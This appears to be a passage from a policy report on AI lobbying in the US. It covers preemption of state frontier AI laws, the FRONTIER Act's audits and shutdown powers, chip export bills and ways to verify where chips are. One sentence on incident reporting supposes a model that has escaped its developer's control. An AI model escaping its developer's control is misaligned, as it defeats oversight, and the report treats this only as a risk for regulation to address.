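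Some incumbents have access to government that lobbying spending figures don't capture. The heads of Nvidia and Oracle have formal roles advising the Trump administration, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter, but in the same quarter the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline. This suggests that spending is a poor guide to what a company can get from this administration, though one episode doesn't show that lobbying is useless, since the outcome might have been worse without it.

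### Who lobbies on AI

Counting only the organisations that mention AI in their filings excludes some unrelated lobbying. In *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of federal lobbying reports and found that more than 1,000 clients lobbied on AI issues in 2025, up from just over 300 in 2022. About a quarter of all federal lobbyists, 3,570 people, worked on AI at least once in 2025.

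Many lobbyists have several clients, so the authors also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82 percent. By industry, the largest groups were:

| Industry | Clients | Lobbyist–client pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 200 | 1,448 |
| Media and entertainment | 54 | 434 |
| Financial services | 58 | 382 |
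| Defence (drawn from several industries) | 57 | 259 |

The media row is misleading because it includes Meta and Google alongside News Corp, Netflix and Spotify. The financial row includes Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments.

Lobbyist counts for individual clients are easier to interpret. The Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Amazon 48. The chip maker AMD had 43, more than Nvidia's 28. The electric utilities' trade body had 38, the cable company Comcast 29 and Walmart 28. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 31 largest clients listed, so neither can have had more than 28. Comcast and Walmart therefore each had at least as many AI lobbyists as either lab.

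The search was broad, though, covering data centres and autonomous vehicles as well as AI. A utility that wants to sell power to a data centre counts the same as a bank that wants its supplier to test a model. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that corporate lobbyists have throttled federal regulation of AI, but their count shows only that these lobbyists were present, and Congress often fails to pass laws for other reasons.

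Bloomberg Government found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million in 2025 from filings that mentioned AI or related terms. Microsoft, Meta and Google paid the most, but the Recording Industry Association of America paid over $1 million, about as much as Nvidia, and the songwriters' society ASCAP paid more than Anthropic. The analysis leaves out companies' own lobbyists and counts the whole fee as AI lobbying even when a filing lists other issues. Its search terms also included "internet of things" and "smart glasses". Even so, media groups are clearly serious participants, at least on copyright.

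### Comments to government agencies

Tran and colleagues analyzed 2,664 comments on federal AI policy to test whether businesses overwhelm officials with technical evidence, a strategy known as information capture. The comments came from dockets at 10 agencies, and each docket had led to a government response, such as a guidance document or report.

The researchers used a language model to extract every source cited in each comment. About four in five of the citations it extracted were correct when checked against hand-labelled comments. They then sorted the commenters by type and compared how much each type cited, adjusting for comment length, docket and organisation.

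Businesses submitted the most comments of any group, but cited less evidence than every other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources, civil-society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses relied heavily on websites, while trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case.

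That is evidence against the idea that businesses win by overwhelming regulators with research, at least in public comments. It is weaker evidence about influence, because an agency may care more about a bank's account of its own operations than about a long bibliography. The study also didn't record what commenters asked for, and many of the dockets never led to a rule, so it couldn't test whether the evidence had any effect. Its "business" category includes OpenAI as well as telecom operators and insurers, so the study can't show whether labs and incumbents behave differently.

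In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration consulted on a question closer to catastrophic risk: how to treat powerful models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 326 responses, of which individuals sent 241, companies 30 and trade associations 9. Companies were more prominent in Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI, where they sent 106 of the 447 published submissions and trade associations sent 30. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials in the US, Australia or Colombia had responded to what the public told them. If that is right, the number of submissions an industry sends may not matter much.

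Older evidence comes from Europe, where the European Commission consulted on a White Paper on AI in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, and received about 1,200 contributions. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of them from companies, NGOs, research institutes and other groups based in the EU. All types of organisation had concerns about AI and supported some mandatory requirements. Businesses worried less about the downsides than other groups did and wanted looser rules, and the difference was larger in countries with stronger AI industries.

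Those results fit the view that businesses weaken rules, but the consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT and did not cover the current duties for frontier AI. The study also compares business as a whole with everyone else, although Tallberg and colleagues point out that leading AI developers may want different rules from other companies.

### Do comments change rules?

Political scientists have disagreed for decades about how much influence businesses have over federal rules. The early studies that Tran and colleagues review found little evidence that this influence was disproportionate. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies tended to move their final rules towards what business commenters had asked for. It did not find the same for other groups.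 Susan Webb Yackee's other work also found that well-resourced commenters had more influence.

Alexander Love's more recent study, which Tran and colleagues also summarise, makes it harder to infer influence from the text of a rule. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials do this because they want a record that will survive a lawsuit, and a large trade association is more likely to sue than a private citizen. A long official reply to CTIA, for example, could mean that the agency had rejected CTIA's position and feared a lawsuit.

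The two findings are compatible, because businesses could have more influence than other groups even if most of their requests fail. Neither study covers frontier AI or state legislatures, but the research may become more relevant once New York's new office starts making rules under the RAISE Act.

### California's two frontier bills

SB 1047 and SB 53 allow a more direct comparison because companies took positions on specific frontier AI bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, as did the California Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from nearly every industry. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators made many of them, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

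SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. It dropped the earlier bill's shutdown and yearly audit requirements. It also dropped a rule that would have applied directly to incumbents by requiring companies that ran large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Newsom signed the bill even though it was opposed by the Consumer Technology Association, whose members include electronics makers and retailers, and Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, both of which lobbied against it.

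A frontier AI law passed over the objections of trade bodies once its content was lighter and a leading lab, Anthropic, supported it. It is unclear whether Anthropic's support mattered more than the trade bodies' opposition, because the lighter content could explain both the lab's endorsement and Newsom's signature. Newsom had also commissioned an expert report on frontier AI after his veto, which gave him his own reason to accept a transparency law. It is also unclear whether cloud providers influenced the removal of the customer-identification duty. They benefited from it, but legislators removed most of the bill's other demanding provisions at the same time.

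### Influence outside the public record

AI policy specialists tend to describe influence that happens before anyone files a comment. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described AI companies shaping which issues officials take up, 13 described direct advocacy, and ten brought up companies' influence over academic research. A lab can do all of this with little effort because officials need its knowledge of models that nobody else has seen. An insurer or telecom operator seldom has an equivalent advantage when officials are setting duties for frontier AI, though a chip maker or cloud provider may have one on computing power.

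The interviews were about AI companies and reflect specialists' impressions, so they can't establish that incumbents matter less. They do suggest why $3 million from a lab might influence a frontier bill more than $13 million from AT&T. Incumbents have more money and staff, but the clearest evidence that they use them to influence frontier duties is opposition from broad trade associations, which did not stop SB 53.

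That advantage should matter more in Congress than it did in California. A bill to override state AI laws would affect rules on how AI is used as well as the duties of frontier developers, so incumbents would have reason to spend heavily on it regardless of their views on catastrophic risk.

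## Telecom operators, companies that use AI and the override of US state laws

Telecom operators and other large customers of AI developers usually ask for lighter AI rules in general. These requests affect catastrophic risk only if the rules they would remove include duties for frontier AI developers. Since early 2025, Congress, the White House and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) have all considered overriding state AI laws, but their proposals differed greatly in which laws they would cover.

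### What the wireless industry asked for

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. The wireless trade body CTIA (2025) answered in March. Its first recommendation was that the government restore the FCC's lapsed power to auction radio spectrum and free more of it for 5G. CTIA argued that AI would add heavily to mobile traffic, and cited a forecast that the United States would be 400 megahertz short of licensed spectrum by 2027 and over 1,400 short by 2032. The forecast dates from April 2023, so AI looks like a new argument for something the industry already wanted.

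CTIA then asked for a uniform national policy, less regulation and a federal law to preempt state AI laws. If the government had to do more, CTIA preferred voluntary standards like the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote with CTIA's help.

CTIA wrote as a customer of AI companies, describing how T-Mobile uses AI to manage its network, Verizon to catch robocalls and AT&T to help customer-service staff. The risks it discussed were mostly fraud, privacy and cybersecurity, and it did not mention catastrophic risk. Its examples of burdensome state laws were Colorado's AI Act and Californian laws on personal data, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content.

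Timing explains some of this, because no state had yet enacted a frontier law. But Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 only six months earlier, after a national debate, and CTIA could have cited the bill as a warning. It did cite a press release that Newsom's office issued on the day of the veto, but only to show that he had signed 17 AI bills that month. CTIA does not seem to have been thinking about frontier duties.

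CTIA asked Congress to override state AI laws without any exception for catastrophic risk, so the request would have covered laws like SB 53 as well as the rules on personal data.

### The argument from telecom law

Operators could also turn to their own regulator, the FCC. It has no general power over AI, but Section 253(a) of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars state and local rules that prohibit or effectively prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service, and Section 253(d) lets the FCC override such rules. In September 2025 the FCC asked in a notice of inquiry whether state limits on the use of AI were "effectively prohibiting" wireline telecommunications services.

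Operators use AI to run their networks and serve customers, and a state AI law may make that harder or more expensive. The argument is that if the burden is great enough, the law in effect prohibits the telecom service, and the FCC can then set the law aside.

INCOMPAS, a trade body for telecom and AI infrastructure companies, made this argument in comments on a separate FCC proposal about wireless infrastructure. Telecompetitor's *Local AI regulation enters into debate over reducing barriers to wireless infrastructure* reported that INCOMPAS counted 1,025 state bills in 2025 that would regulate some form of AI development. INCOMPAS asked the FCC to declare that such measures fall within Section 253(a), and to preempt them where necessary. CTIA complained about conflicting state requirements in the same proceeding.

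In December 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined 23 attorneys general in a letter opposing the FCC's inquiry. They argued that the FCC has no authority over information services such as AI, and that its notice was too vague to support a rule (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Associations of mayors, cities and counties told the FCC that an AI law covering banks, hospitals and shops is not telecom regulation just because telecom operators also use AI.

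That objection is even stronger for duties on frontier AI developers. A state rule on AI-generated calls at least applies to the operator. To preempt SB 53 under Section 253, the FCC would have to find that making Anthropic publish a safety framework effectively stops Verizon from offering a telephone service. The FCC asked about uses of AI. INCOMPAS also included bills on AI development, but it represents companies that build AI infrastructure as well as operators, so the operators may not have been behind that addition. A notice of inquiry only gathers views, and the FCC would need further proceedings before it could preempt anything.

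### From a moratorium to a federal floor

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee had tried a much blunter method, adding the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's biggest lobbying spender, supported the moratorium, which fitted what CTIA had requested two months before. Opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Music-industry groups also campaigned against it. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, though the margin exaggerates the opposition because supporters such as Ted Cruz voted with the majority once they had lost.

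This proposal came closer than any other general push for lighter rules to blocking legal duties for frontier AI, because California had not yet passed SB 53.

Supporters next tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Bonta and a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose it, and Congress left it out of the bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving leftover federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which funds states to extend internet networks, and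 is what remains after a state has paid for construction.

The order made telecom policy central to the dispute over AI law, but there is little sign that telecom operators prompted it. CTIA had asked the White House to work with Congress on preemption, and its submission did not mention withholding broadband grants. An order also can't repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

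On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, welcomed the framework's urgency. Its president, Matt Schruers, also said that an overly restrictive approach that ignored differences in risk might face legal challenges. CCIA's position belongs in the mixed category because its members include both cloud providers and AI developers.

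#### The preemption clause becomes narrower

On 4 June 2026 the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would suspend some state AI laws for three years. The suspension was narrower than the 2025 ban. It covered state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that the draft could override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but would leave rules on companion bots and commercial chatbots alone. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

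A suspension like this would have been of little use to a telecom operator, because it would have kept the state rules the operator has to follow and suspended rules that apply to its suppliers.

The technology industry had better access to the people working on the bill than most groups have. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a nonprofit tied to the Information Technology Industry Council flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in late May for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Obernolte and Trahan released the draft four days after the aides returned.

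The council praised the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen attacked it for weakening the states. But the 269-page draft was probably close to finished before the aides left for Texas, so the trip is better evidence of access than of influence over the text. The council also got only part of what it wanted. Shaw says it lobbied for voluntary safety standards as well as preemption, but the draft would have required large developers to undergo outside audits twice a year.

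On 23 July, after seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws. Developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo yearly audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

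Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. Section 9(c) would let states continue to regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own AI purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law Section 9(b) was aimed at.

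Preemption had started as a demand from business in general, but it now covered little beyond frontier duties. It might even have made things worse for deployers, because a state legislature that wanted to act on AI but could no longer impose such duties on developers would have had more reason to regulate the banks, airlines and telecom operators that use their models.

That may be why it was hard to find business groups among the bill's supporters. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quoted nine organisations in support. Most work on AI safety or AI policy, and none was a telecom or general business association. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". A sponsor chooses whom to quote, so an absence from the list does not prove opposition, but Trahan's office would probably have quoted an endorsement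 from the Chamber or CTIA if it had one.

Safety groups also have a stronger claim to have narrowed the clause. Nat Purser of the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, praised the "narrower preemption" and said it followed substantial engagement with the sponsors. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). These statements are fairly good evidence of influence, though politicians tend to credit broad coalitions.

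No similar account links the clause to the wireless industry. Obernolte's office wanted to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. CTIA uses the same word, but so does nearly everyone who argues for preemption.

Some advocates still objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the preemption clause and the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. Senate negotiators were working on a different deal. Their September draft combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

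On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. The July version had set a ceiling in its three areas. By early December Congress had three serious frontier bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

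The midterm elections explain the November change better than business lobbying does, because CCIA and its allies wanted a single national rulebook. Democrats had won the House about two weeks earlier, so the sponsors now needed a bill that a Democratic majority might pass. H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and if no version passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

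### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA supported its case with a November 2025 estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI. Only the remaining $39 billion or so could come from lower spending.

The $561 billion tax figure assumes that state laws slow adoption by a certain amount, that preemption would undo the delay, that faster adoption would raise productivity, and that the government would collect tax on the result. Broadband Breakfast points out that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. Federal taxes equal about 17 percent of US output, so as a rough calculation, $561 billion in revenue requires some $3.3 trillion in extra output over ten years, or around 1 percent of GDP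 in an average year. For the figure to be right, state AI laws would have to be reducing output by that much already, or be about to.

Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law. Counts of introduced bills, including the count INCOMPAS gave the FCC, therefore greatly overstate how many rules companies will face.

The estimate is even less useful for deciding what to do about frontier duties. When Wagener published it, SB 53 was the only state frontier law that had been signed. A hospital or retailer adopting AI has no duties under SB 53, and the law would affect it only by leading developers to raise prices or release models later. Rules on hiring, chatbots and privacy are much more likely to slow adoption, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left those in place. So even if Wagener's estimate is right for a complete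 override, the clause the House was considering would probably not produce most of the gain.

State legislators have not been very receptive to CCIA's arguments either. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of fragmented regulation, but he signed it.

### What would happen to the Illinois audit

Illinois's yearly outside audit, due to start on 1 January 2028, shows what the two kinds of preemption would do.

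Under the July text, Illinois could not enforce SB 315. The word "new" in Section 9(b) leaves a little room to argue otherwise, since Illinois enacted its law before Congress could pass the federal one. But the clause covers enforcement as well as adoption, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan listed SB 315 among the clause's targets.

The developer would still be audited every year under the FRONTIER Act. Like the Illinois audit, this one tests whether a developer follows its safety framework, and the auditor and developer may not have financial ties. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate, which the Illinois audit does not cover.

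The federal bill would also change which developers are audited. Illinois's audit covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The federal audit would cover those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A young lab that has spent billions on AI but has relatively little revenue would be audited only under the federal bill, while a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would be audited only in Illinois.

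The more serious problem is the gap between the end of state requirements and the start of federal ones. Section 9 would override state laws as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have at least a year to arrange the first federal audit. If Congress had enacted the July text on 1 July 2027, Illinois's audits could not have begun in January 2028, and the federal deadline would not have arrived until July of that year. The gap for safety frameworks would have been longer, because California and New York would have lost the power to enforce their requirements in July 2027, a year before the federal one began. Developers would presumably have kept their existing frameworks online, and the EU's rules would still have applied to them, but no American government could have penalised them for ignoring a framework during that year. AVERI asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force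 until the federal replacements were ready.

Trahan had released only a summary of the November revision by the end of that month, so the floor preemption column below is inferred from the general principle.

| | July text | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's existing audit | Illinois cannot enforce it | Survives where it is stricter than the federal audit |
| Developer above Illinois's revenue threshold but below the federal spending threshold | No audit | Illinois audit |
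| Period before the first federal audit | No audit | Illinois audit, if the federal text treats it as stricter |
| A later Illinois law with tougher audits | Barred | Allowed |

If a developer were covered by both federal and Illinois law, much would depend on how Congress defined "stricter". A court might compare the two laws as a whole, and the federal scheme could then displace Illinois's audit for the largest labs. Or it might compare them provision by provision, and Illinois's 30-day deadline for publishing audit results could remain in force even if the rest did not.

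The last row of the table probably matters most, because the rules on frontier AI are young. California is already considering mandatory verification and auditors inside the labs. The July text would have barred states from trying such measures, even after an accident exposed a weakness in the federal rules. A floor would let states add them, which is its main drawback for a developer that operates nationally, since different states could require different audits.

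### Do deployers push duties onto developers?

Votes on preemption are a poor test of whether deployers want stricter rules for developers, because people can vote the same way for different reasons. Deployers' requests about how to divide responsibility with developers are more informative.

Near the end of its 2025 submission, CTIA asked policymakers to match responsibilities to each company's role, and to treat a deployer as a developer only if it changes a model in a "transformative and extensive way". Fine-tuning a model for the company's own needs would not count. This would protect operators from developers' duties without adding to those duties.

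The distinction could occasionally matter under a frontier law. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so an operator that adapted a very large downloaded model might worry that it had become a frontier developer. It would seldom face the heavier duties, which also apply only to companies that spend $1 billion on AI, and it would not have to produce a transparency report for a model it used only internally. CTIA's request would weaken frontier duties only if a company could make dangerous changes to a model and still call the work fine-tuning. That is conceivable, since Ball's objection to SB 1047 in 2024 was partly about how much fine-tuned models should count.

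The US Chamber of Commerce made a related argument in October 2026, when New York's City Council was considering a package of AI bills. In its testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), the Chamber complained that broad definitions could cover customer-service tools and productivity software, which it considered less risky than frontier AI. It also said the council should consider whether it needed the bills at all, now that New York State had the RAISE Act.

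Although this could support an argument for placing duties on developers, the Chamber proposed none for frontier models and cited an existing frontier law as a reason for the city to do less. One bill would have required third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. The Chamber wanted to limit this to clearly defined high-risk applications, and to replace compulsory approval with assessment and documentation. Under these changes, even a frontier model with a dangerous capability would go on sale without outside approval. The Chamber also wanted companies to have enough time to verify facts before reporting an AI incident. That is reasonable for a minor fault, but the delay could be dangerous if a model had escaped its developer's control.

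The Chamber did support emergency planning by the city and protection for employees and contractors who report public-safety concerns in good faith. It opposed bounties for whistleblowers and a right for private citizens to sue.

America's AI Deployer Council, a newer group, comes closer to asking for frontier duties. It launched on 19 November 2026, the same day that Trahan announced floor preemption. *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* (Mills, 2026) lists its seven members as FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. The council argues that Washington has listened mainly to AI and technology companies and has left out the businesses that use AI.

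John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the companies using their models, even though those companies must manage the consequences. The July FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to the Under Secretary and to state attorneys general who opted to receive them. If the council wants a legal duty to inform the companies too, it would be asking more of developers than that bill or the state laws do, which would be a fairly clear case of incumbents helping to strengthen the rules.

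Such a duty could modestly reduce catastrophic risk. JPMorgan has security staff who could check whether the same fault had affected its own systems, and a customer that spends heavily on a model can demand a repair more effectively than most regulators can. The benefits depend on what the reports contain and who receives them. Warning thousands of companies about a flaw before the developer has fixed it would also help anyone trying to exploit it.

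Bailey also has the opposite concern, that a safety incident could lead to a "kill switch" and that abruptly shutting down a model would create new dangers for companies that have built it into critical systems. This concern has some basis, since US export controls took Anthropic's models offline in the second quarter of 2026.

The July FRONTIER Act would have given the Commerce Secretary a regular legal power to order such shutdowns. In an emergency, the Secretary could act before notifying the developer. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model unless it exempted them, so an airline's customised copy could stop working along with the original. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, but the bill gives the airline no similar right. The Secretary could limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, which could in principle let a hospital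 keep using the model while cutting off the public.

Deployers could respond to this power by pressing for advance notice or a long wind-down period in every case, which would weaken an order just when a model was most dangerous. Or they could ask developers to help them prepare a fallback, such as a second supplier or an older model, so that the government could use the power without grounding aircraft. Mills reports the worry but no specific proposal from the council, so it is too early to tell which approach the council will choose.

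## Chip makers, cloud providers and control over computing power

Every frontier developer depends on chip makers and cloud providers, so a government could find or stop a dangerous training run through them. Both industries lobby over rules that would make this possible, but the debate is nearly always about China. Their influence is therefore easier to see than the telecom industry's, but harder to connect to catastrophic risk.

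### Why computing power is a point of control

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to train a model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms over the internet at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to ship and a customs officer can seize. A cluster large enough to train a frontier model also uses as much electricity as a town, which makes it hard to hide.

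Computing power is easy to count, too. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, a single chip would take about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American frontier laws. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 chips, which would cost about $140 million to rent at $2 per chip per hour. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be enough, but a run of this size is still far beyond most organisations.

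Few companies can supply the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the chips' finest features.

Several proposals on catastrophic risk rely on these facts. The simplest is the computing threshold that decides which models SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act cover. Developers count their own operations, so the threshold works without help from chip makers if developers are honest. Finding a developer that hides its work is harder. Proposals for doing so would have cloud providers report large training runs, chip makers build location checks into their products, or governments license large clusters. An international agreement to limit training would need similar tools, because each country would want proof that the others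 were complying.

Control over computing power has limits. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and someone who steals or downloads a finished model can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Restricting chips can delay a dangerous model or reveal who is training one, but it does much less once copies of the model are circulating.

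### How the GAIN AI Act failed

In 2025 some members of Congress tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a law it must pass. The Act would have required chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD to offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In early December, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the Act out of the defence bill.

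According to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, Nvidia opposed the Act, while Microsoft and Amazon, two of its largest customers, supported it because it would have protected their access to hardware. AI safety advocates and members of Congress who favour a hard line on China also supported it. Nvidia argued that the Act would restrict global competition and was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips.

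Nvidia got what it wanted, but the White House also lobbied against the Act. The White House AI adviser, David Sacks, had repeatedly suggested selling more American chips to China to strengthen US leadership in technology, and he may have held that view regardless of what Nvidia did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited the Capitol on 3 December, but Bloomberg reported the decision the same day, so the visit is weak evidence that he changed anyone's mind. The episode suggests that Nvidia can defeat a chip bill when the president also opposes it, but it is unclear whether Nvidia can do so alone.

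It is also uncertain whether the Act would have reduced catastrophic risk. Chips that Chinese developers could not buy would have gone to American companies, including the labs that train the most capable models. The safety advocates who backed the Act presumably thought slowing Chinese developers was worth giving those labs more chips.

### Three bills in the 2027 defence bill

Supporters of chip controls tried again in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced three bills, and by November they were in a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026).

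The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review exports of advanced chips much as it reviews arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before an export licence took effect, and Congress could then block the sale by passing a joint resolution. However, the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The Act would probably do more to publicise and delay sales than to prevent them.

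The MATCH Act would push US allies to restrict sales of more chipmaking equipment to China, since American limits are less effective if a Chinese manufacturer can buy similar machines from the Netherlands or Japan. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips after export so that officials could detect smuggling.

None of the three had become law by mid-November. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, but the chambers still had to agree on a final text. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that lawmakers had added the AI OVERWATCH Act in July, and that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften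 the chip provisions. In November, The Straits Times still described all three as slated for "possible inclusion" in the final bill.

A former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia for several months told Reuters that people considered the company the biggest opponent of the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, has also opposed the measures, arguing that they could hurt American competitiveness and complicate export policy.

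In November, lawmakers and advocates said Congress had become more likely to pass the bills after reports that Huang had a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bills, thought the White House was still the main obstacle, as it had been with the GAIN AI Act.

### Can companies track their chips?

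The argument over the Chip Security Act is the most revealing because it is partly about engineering. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the bill in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have the Commerce Secretary set standards for chip security mechanisms.

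Companies could verify a chip's location by inspecting the data centre, having the customer attest that the chip is there, or using a signal from the chip itself. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes the signal as the hardest of the three to evade. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, judged the signal the most cost-effective.

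One version of the signal measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a request, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds of the request proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres. A smuggler can slow the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not pass for one in Singapore unless someone had copied its key to another machine. The method gives only a rough location, but it can distinguish between distant countries. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that its developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

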